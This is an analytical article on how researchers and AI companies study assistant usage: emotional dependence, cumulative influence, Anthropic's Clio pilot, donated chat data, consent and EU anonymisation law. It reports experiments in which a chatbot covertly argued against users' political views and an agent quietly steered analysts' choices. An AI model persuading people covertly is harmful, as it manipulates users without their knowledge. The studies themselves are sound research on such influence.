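In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed individual people's emotional use of ChatGPT, mainly through its Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak with the assistant. They ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations. The classifiers labeled, for example, whether the user expressed affection or the assistant used a pet name. To protect privacy, the researchers kept only the labels, each tied to an internal user identifier, and did not read the conversations.

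The study compared a random group of voice users with a group of heavy users, defined as anyone who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any day. Emotional signals were more common among the heavy users, but varied widely from person to person. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for these signals. In the top tenth for a given classifier, some people triggered it in more than half their conversations.

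The researchers then fitted a line to each heavy user's daily rate over up to three months. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small number rose clearly. A study of cumulative influence would look for the people with rising lines. However, some heavy users had as few as 14 days of use, so chance alone would produce some rising lines. People also joined the heavy-user group on a day of unusually heavy use, so part of the decline among the others may have been a return to their normal habits. Phang and colleagues also say they could not tell from the logs whether the assistant or something else in a person's life had caused a rise.

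OpenAI filled some of the gaps with an 11-question pop-up survey and linked the 4,076 responses to the identifiers. People who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the emotional classifiers more often. That supports the classifiers, although the comparison covered only about 400 people. Respondents were also self-selected, and the pop-up appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

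### A month with an assigned chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a randomized trial by the same team. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or otherwise problematic use.

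In an early sample of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations, most of the classifiers triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But the trial, in which the researchers decided who used voice, found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional signals. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. An analyst with only the logs could easily have concluded that talking aloud makes people more emotional with an assistant.

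By the end of the month, participants were on average slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused them.

People assigned to voice reported less emotional dependence than people assigned to text, by an estimated 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 5. These estimates adjust for how long people used the chatbot, but the assigned mode affected usage time. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. This is a weakness because adjusting for a result of the assignment can reintroduce bias that randomization would otherwise prevent. The apparent benefits of voice also shrank or disappeared among people who used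 it for longer.

People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, depend on it more, use it in more problematic ways and have less contact with other people. But the researchers assigned only a minimum amount of daily use, and people who socialized less at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more. Social withdrawal may therefore have been a result of heavy use or a cause of it.

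Even this trial was not well suited to detecting slow effects. A month is short, and most people did little more than the required five minutes. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so they would have missed any change in the first few days. Some of the 1,558 people who did not finish may also have reacted differently from those who did. Phang and colleagues expect any effect to fall mainly on a small group of very heavy users and warn that it could disappear in an average across the whole platform.

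### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested influence on opinions in a more recent experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

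| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with openly persuasive chatbots probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force people into such conversations. Their result is also good evidence against the idea that small nudges must add up to a large effect. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04. The true effect of hidden persuasion could therefore be zero, but even an effect two standard errors above the estimate, about 0.12, would be only a third of the effect of one open conversation.

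The average could still hide larger changes in a few people. The chatbot argued only when the subject arose, so participants who never mentioned economic policy would have received no persuasion. If only one in ten had raised it, and nobody else changed, an average of 0.034 would mean a shift of 0.34 among those who did. Eight weeks on a single policy also provides little evidence about emotional dependence, or about users who seek an assistant's approval of what they already believe, which was the common pattern in the Claude conversations.

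A company with only the chatbot's logs might not have noticed anything. Because the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, it pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. If the participants had been evenly split, a facet recording the direction of its arguments would have shown as many for the policy as against it, and the average opinion could have stayed the same even as individual opinions changed. A facet recording whether the assistant disagreed with the user would have worked better, but only when the user had stated a view. To measure the effect, Velez and colleagues needed to know each person's view beforehand.

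A large company could detect much smaller effects than this experiment could. Reliably detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations with a simple comparison would take about 13,600 people in each group, and fewer if the analysis adjusted for their earlier opinions. A company whose assistant has a billion users could easily recruit that many people, but getting their informed consent is harder because telling people exactly what researchers are measuring can change how they respond.

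### Linking surveys to conversations

Asking people to join a long-term panel would avoid some of these problems. A company could invite a random sample of users and ask to compare their survey answers with labels from their conversations. Those who agree would answer questions about their beliefs, habits and relationships at the start, then every few months. Software would label their conversations and match the labels to the survey answers inside a restricted system, and researchers would receive only totals and averages. Participants would need to be able to leave and have their records deleted.

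A company can keep lasting records on a panel of a few thousand consenting users without keeping them on everybody. Consent also matters in its own right. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, and their trial obtained explicit consent to analyze individual data. The panel would still need strong privacy protection, because an intruder who knew that someone had joined would have far fewer people to search through.

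The surveys should measure outcomes rather than ask people whether the assistant has influenced them, because people may not know. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in data analysis work with an AI agent on a policy recommendation. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

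Polling people on the same question before and after does not depend on this kind of self-knowledge, but it does not by itself show that the assistant caused a change. To show that, the company would still have to vary something at random among the people who had agreed to take part, such as whether the assistant remembers earlier conversations.

People who join a panel will differ from those who refuse. The company can partly check this by comparing the two groups' ordinary aggregate statistics. If long personal conversations make up 5% of use among panel members and 10% among everyone else, it can give more weight to the members who have many such conversations. It cannot correct for differences that don't appear in the logs, such as how many friends someone has.

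The panel also has to include enough people who change. Suppose an assistant strongly affects 2% of its users. A panel of 400 would include only about eight of them, and a panel of 10,000 would be needed to include 200. If half of those affected are among the heaviest tenth of users, a panel of 2,000 people from that tenth would also include about 200. Inviting people because they use the assistant heavily is less intrusive than inviting them because a classifier has labeled them dependent, but a panel of heavy users would provide little information about the affected people who use the assistant less.

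## Who can study the data and which conversations are missing

Only the company that runs an assistant can draw a random sample of its users or their conversations. Outside researchers need the company's cooperation to get such a sample, so the company largely decides which questions anyone can study.

In August 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, complained that AI companies let researchers test products for harmful behavior but told them nothing about how people used those products. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) warned that policymakers cannot investigate harms they don't know about. Companies have since published a great deal about usage, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that these reports often cover the questions that interest the company rather than those that interest outsiders. Publishing the clusters doesn't solve this. For example,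 if no facet recorded which names Claude suggested, nobody can work out from the published results how many café owners were offered Bean There.

### Anthropic's pilot with three outside teams

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude's users: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic believes they were the first outsiders to run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. It chose them because they had expertise it lacked and because it already knew and trusted them.

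Each team wrote its own research questions, and Anthropic's staff helped turn them into facets. After a trial on WildChat and a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran Clio on its own servers and paid for the runs. Staff read every open-ended cluster before sending each team its results. The outside researchers never saw a conversation or operated the tool.

| Team | Subject | Sample, about 250,000 conversations each | Open-ended clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
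|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people work with Claude | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | Claude.ai | 3.33%, plus one whole facet | 3.85% |
| METR | How much time a coding agent saves | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The contracts limited Anthropic's review to users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The teams could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how their drafts described Clio, and it had the final say over which data to share.

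Anthropic says it shared most clusters that described misuse and held back only those that explained how users got around its safeguards. The Stanford paper instead describes the missing data as conversations that broke the usage policies. If Anthropic's description is correct, researchers who want to study misuse can still find most of those clusters in the data.

### What the teams found

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presented Stanford's results in November. The researchers had Claude rate the stakes of each task by how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see it, and how much damage it could do. Of the conversations with a task to rate, Claude rated 44% "consequential" and another 12% "high stakes". In legal and financial guidance, it rated about 24% high stakes.

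Anthropic had summarized this in August as people delegating consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations. But 34% of conversations contained no task to rate, so the share of all conversations is about 37% (0.56 × 0.66). Readers can make this correction because the Stanford team published both numbers.

People led the work in 72% of conversations, while Claude did most or all of it in 18%. As the stakes rose, conversations got longer, from an average of 6.5 turns for the least important tasks to 12.4 for the most important, and the share of users who mainly took Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. This is some evidence that people don't passively accept whatever an assistant gives them. It is weaker evidence about cumulative influence, since someone can rewrite every draft and still gradually adopt the assistant's view of a problem.

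The team had little opportunity to check Claude's ratings. For each facet, the researchers labeled 10 WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of a small Claude model. The labels initially agreed 56% of the time. The researchers then revised the prompts until the model got all 10 right, so they tested the final prompts on the same conversations they had used to fix them. Even on 10 new conversations, a model that was right only 74% of the time would get all 10 right about one time in 20.

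They also ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers spread across the categories, using entropy divided by its maximum possible value. The main facets scored between 0.75 and 0.80, where 0 means every conversation got the same label. This score can reveal a facet that puts nearly everything in one category, but it can't show whether the labels are correct, because a model that chose labels at random would score 1.

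Oxford and METR had only early results when Anthropic described the pilot in August. The Oxford team found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. But Claude rated both sides of each conversation, so if it judged a conversation friendly overall, it might have rated both participants as warmer. For METR, Anthropic chose a sampling period that included a model release, and METR found that newer models seemed to save more time. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. Its estimates correlated with completion times from an earlier study of developers, but they would correlate just as well if they were all double the true times.

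None of the teams set out to follow individual users over months or to measure how similar Claude's replies to different people were. The pilot shows that outsiders can use a company's data to study their own questions, but it did not directly test cumulative influence or homogenization.

### Why tests on WildChat did not carry over

Some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, partly because of how the WildChat dataset was collected. *WildChat* (2024) describes a free chatbot service that required no account and asked users to agree to the collection and sharing of their conversations, so someone with a confidential legal problem had good reason not to use it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that the chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, so the users were probably more technical and more online than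 most people.

Suppose Claude labels creative requests correctly 98% of the time and requests for professional advice 70% of the time. If 80% of the test conversations are creative and the rest ask for professional advice, its overall accuracy is 92%. If only 20% of the real traffic is creative, accuracy falls to 76% with the same model and prompt.

Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing test conversations to match the mix of topics that Anthropic has published. They would need enough WildChat conversations about each topic, and those would still come from WildChat's users. For subjects that people rarely discuss on a public service, authorized staff at Anthropic could check a small sample of real conversations, or the researchers could write synthetic ones.

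### Conversations that people agree to share

Critics of the companies' reports have begun to assemble their own data. *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (Guo) reports researchers' complaint that companies release only the data they want others to see. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student, says there is no independent source to corroborate the companies' data. She and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, led the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines seven existing datasets of conversations collected with users' consent. It covers 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, from 2023 to 2025.

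The project also applied Anthropic's filtering method to these conversations. A personal blog post, Ready Thoughts' *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know What a New AI Study Just Proved* (2026), gives some of the results:

| Subject | AI Observatory | Anthropic's published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
| Adult and illicit topics | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
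| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

The post does not explain what each percentage is a share of, and it would be surprising if more than a quarter of all conversations involved harassment or hate. Using the same filter on both sets of conversations makes a difference in method a less likely explanation for the gaps. But the Observatory's users are not a random sample of Claude's. One of its seven datasets is WildChat, which has the biases already described. The Observatory's conversations also come from many models over three years, and there are only about five per user on average, so a few very active people could account for much of a rare category. The gaps are a good reason to want independent access to Claude's data, but they don't show that Anthropic's figures for its own users are wrong.

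*AI Fiction in the Wild* criticizes recent company reports for not mentioning erotic conversations at all, although other evidence shows that people have them. This criticism is narrower and does not depend on comparing samples. The companies may have counted them under a broad heading such as content creation, in which case the totals could be accurate without revealing anything about erotic conversations.

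People can also give researchers their own chat histories. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 US volunteers let researchers analyze their ChatGPT use from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. In conversations about politics, users asked for evidence 0.22% and brought in an outside source 0.36% of the time. When they disputed an answer, they mostly asserted a view they already held. Some may have checked the answers elsewhere, which the chat histories would not show.

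The Rutgers project also shows that the share of conversations about health depends heavily on the definition. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but the figure was 22% when a classifier was used to detect health in every conversation and emotional support was included. Two companies using different definitions could publish figures this far apart for identical traffic.

A major advantage of donated histories over the data from Anthropic's pilot is that they keep each person's conversations together. *Bowling with ChatGPT* followed the same people over time, and conversations in which the participant took up a suggestion from ChatGPT quadrupled during the study, most noticeably after the release of GPT-4o. This increase could be an early sign of cumulative influence, or newer models may simply have made more suggestions. To tell the two apart, researchers could calculate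 the share of suggestions that people accepted.

But people choose whether to take part in these studies, and those who know researchers will read their conversations may write differently. To reduce the second problem, *ShareChat* (2025) uses 142,808 conversations that users of five assistants had already made public. However, people are more likely to publish an impressive or funny exchange than one of many conversations about a failing marriage.

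### Why companies limit access

Privacy is the reason Anthropic emphasizes most. It wanted the outside teams' results to pass the same legal and privacy review as its own research, which made the pilot slow by its standards and took a lot of staff time. The teams started in February, and the first full paper came out in November. Anthropic has invited other researchers to express interest but has not decided how many studies it can support.

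Users have reason to want this caution. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, more than email or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and over a third had discussed their finances.

Companies also want to protect their business secrets. In a separate project, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where they depended on redacted evidence. Statistics about café names are much less useful to a competitor,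 so companies should rarely have this reason to withhold data from studies of homogenization, though they could have it for a study of why users leave.

A company has more influence when it chooses the researchers than when it reviews their drafts. Anthropic says it did not steer the studies toward flattering results, and nothing in the published findings suggests otherwise. But it picked partners it already trusted, and the public can't see studies that a company turned down. An independent panel could choose among proposals, or the company could publish the questions it rejected and its reasons. Either step would make selective access easier to notice but wouldn't speed up the reviews.

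### What one company's sample leaves out

The pilot covered only people on Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic excluded Team and Enterprise customers, as well as software that other companies build on Claude through its application programming interface (API). These exclusions affect the findings about how people use AI. In a January 2026 report on economic use, Anthropic found that in just over half of Claude.ai conversations people were learning, refining work or getting feedback, whereas API traffic was mostly automated tasks.

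API traffic could matter a lot for homogenization. Suppose a website builder uses Claude to fill in a suggested business name before the customer types anything. Thousands of café owners could receive similar names without opening Claude, and a study of Claude.ai would include none of these suggestions. The website builder's records would be the better source.

Some business customers also have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their conversations after answering and so cannot sample them later. The provider could calculate a few totals as the conversations pass through, but only if the agreement allowed it and only for questions chosen in advance.

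Companies have studied some business use separately from consumer use. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), the counterpart to OpenAI's study of consumer ChatGPT, analyzed de-identified data from ChatGPT Enterprise without anyone manually reading customers' messages. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and includes a sample of 15,000 conversations a day from February 14 to 21, 2026. Software processed the conversations where no person could read them, and Microsoft's privacy reviewers approved the totals before release. To compare three industries, the researchers chose 5 to 11 companies in each that had already adopted Copilot heavily, so the results provide little information about companies where employees tried it and stopped.

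No provider's logs include people who use only a competitor's assistant or none at all. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD analysis, uses web traffic to compare chatbot use across countries and demographic groups. Traffic data can show who visits a chatbot's website but not what they discuss there. Homogenization also affects people who never use an assistant, because they see cafés and read cover letters that assistants helped shape. These people are a natural comparison group for studying cumulative influence, but researchers would have to survey them.

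### Effects shared by several assistants

Combining different companies' reports would fill some of these gaps if the reports measured the same things. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares how three of the companies classified conversations by kind of work. All three started from O*NET, a US database of occupations and their tasks, but used it differently.

| Company | Approximate number of conversations | Model that classified them | Categories in the published results |
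|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 million | Claude | Specific tasks, in groups the company created |
| Microsoft | 200,000 | GPT-4o | Intermediate work activities |
| OpenAI | 1 million | GPT-5 mini | Broad work activities, plus 24 categories of its own |

If Anthropic reported more legal drafting than OpenAI, the reason could be that Claude's users do more of it, that the two companies' models classify the same request differently, or that OpenAI counts some drafting under a broader category.

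Even accurate figures from each company can mislead when people move between assistants. Suppose two assistants have a million users each, and 1,000 of each assistant's users depend on it heavily. If 500 of the first assistant's heavily dependent users switch to the second and depend on it just as much, the first company's rate falls from 0.10% to 0.05% and the second's rises to 0.15%. The first company might attribute its drop to a safety improvement, although the total across both assistants is still 2,000.

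People who use several assistants create a similar problem. If the café owner asks each of three assistants about her sister 10 times in a month, a system that looks for 25 conversations about the same relationship will miss her at all three companies. The companies could find her by linking their users' accounts, but that would create a far more intrusive record than any of them holds now. A consenting panel is a better way to study these people, because each participant can export their histories from every assistant they use.

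Companies could calculate population totals without exchanging any conversations. They could agree on a small set of questions, answer them with the same open model and prompt, and report results for the same months, both per conversation and per user. They could also test the model and prompt on a shared set of conversations that people had already labeled, which would have to include the languages and subjects common at each company.

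Someone would have to organize this, and a competitor would be an awkward choice. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues for government involvement, on the grounds that governments know too little about how different sectors use AI to notice cross-sector risks such as overreliance. A public body could maintain the questions and the test set while each company kept its own logs.

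### Consent and surveillance

Anthropic's research with Clio relies on the company's privacy policy, which Tamkin and colleagues say allows it to analyze aggregated and anonymized interactions. Claude.ai users did not separately agree to take part in the Stanford or Oxford study. The Claude Code users in METR's sample had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data to improve its models, which is not the same as agreeing to a study by an outside group.

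The survey of ChatGPT users suggests that people care about both consent and anonymity. Participants judged hypothetical cases of data sharing that varied in seven ways, and their judgments depended on the conditions of the transfer, such as informed consent and anonymization. Clio's research results are anonymized but produced without users' specific consent.

Asking everyone to opt in would bring back the biases of donated data. Letting people opt out would usually distort the results less. Suppose 10% of users opt out, and a sensitive behavior occurs in 0.3% of their conversations but only 0.1% of everyone else's. If all users have the same number of conversations, the measured rate is 0.10% instead of the true 0.12%. An error of that size is tolerable for most purposes, and an opt-out would let people who object to the monitoring keep using the assistant.

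A second concern is that a tool built for aggregate research could become a tool for watching individuals. This would require no new technology, since a facet that records whether a user plans to attend a protest works the same way as one that records a harmless topic. Anthropic already traces some results to accounts when it looks for abuse. According to its *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the research version never analyzes a specific person's behavior, and strict controls limit the safety version to a small number of authorized staff. In the pilot, staff gave aggregated data about violations to the company's safeguards team.

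These replies are reasonable, but most describe rules that Anthropic could change, or that a government might try to make it change. Keeping less data offers stronger protection, because nobody can trace a result to an account if the link no longer exists. Google's sealed hardware also lets outsiders see some changes, but not which questions analysts ask.

Aggregate results can also harm a whole group without identifying any of its members. The Stanford data include 153 country clusters. If a similar study reported how often people in each country asked about something illegal there, a government could crack down on everyone in its country. Anthropic's threat model does not count facts about large populations as privacy harms. Anthropic instead considers concerns about groups when it designs and approves each study, so outsiders have to trust its reviewers to notice a question that could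 harm a group before Clio runs it.

### What the law covers

European law matters here mainly because it determines when results stop being personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data. On July 7, 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The draft sets out the three tests that Anthropic adopted for its pilot, which are isolation, linkage and inference. Data that pass all three are safely anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis but may still be anonymous.

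Whether data count as personal can differ from one organization to another. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends an independent research institute extracts from patient records that do not identify anyone by themselves. Whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute could do with them, even though the hospital can still identify the patients. If the institute were working on the hospital's behalf, the hospital's ability to identify the patients would make the extracts personal data for both.

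Published data has to meet a higher standard of anonymity. The EDPB cites a case about a press release in which the EU's highest court considered what investigative journalists could find out, because the release was meant for them. Anthropic put the clusters from its pilot on a public website, so the relevant readers include skilled investigators as well as the three research teams. Anthropic assumed an intruder with the most capable AI models, which fits the court's approach, and the Imperial College audit tested the clusters against such an intruder.

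Another case cited by the EDPB could affect long-term panels. The court ruled that an organization collecting personal data had to inform people about who would receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them. A company that gave researchers one coded record per user, with a rating for each month, would probably have to tell those users about the researchers. Clio has to read personal conversations to produce its results, so the GDPR applies to that step for users the law protects, even if the results are anonymous.

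These rules may change. The public consultation on the draft ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) noted that the EU was also negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that touched on the definition of personal data.

Defining anonymous data does not require a company to collect or share it. The EU's AI Act provides for monitoring after release, but mainly to check that high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, still meet the Act's requirements. A company could do that without measuring whether cover letters were becoming more alike. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what outside researchers want because it lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A similar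 right for AI assistants could let researchers who are not a company's chosen partners submit a facet for it to run.
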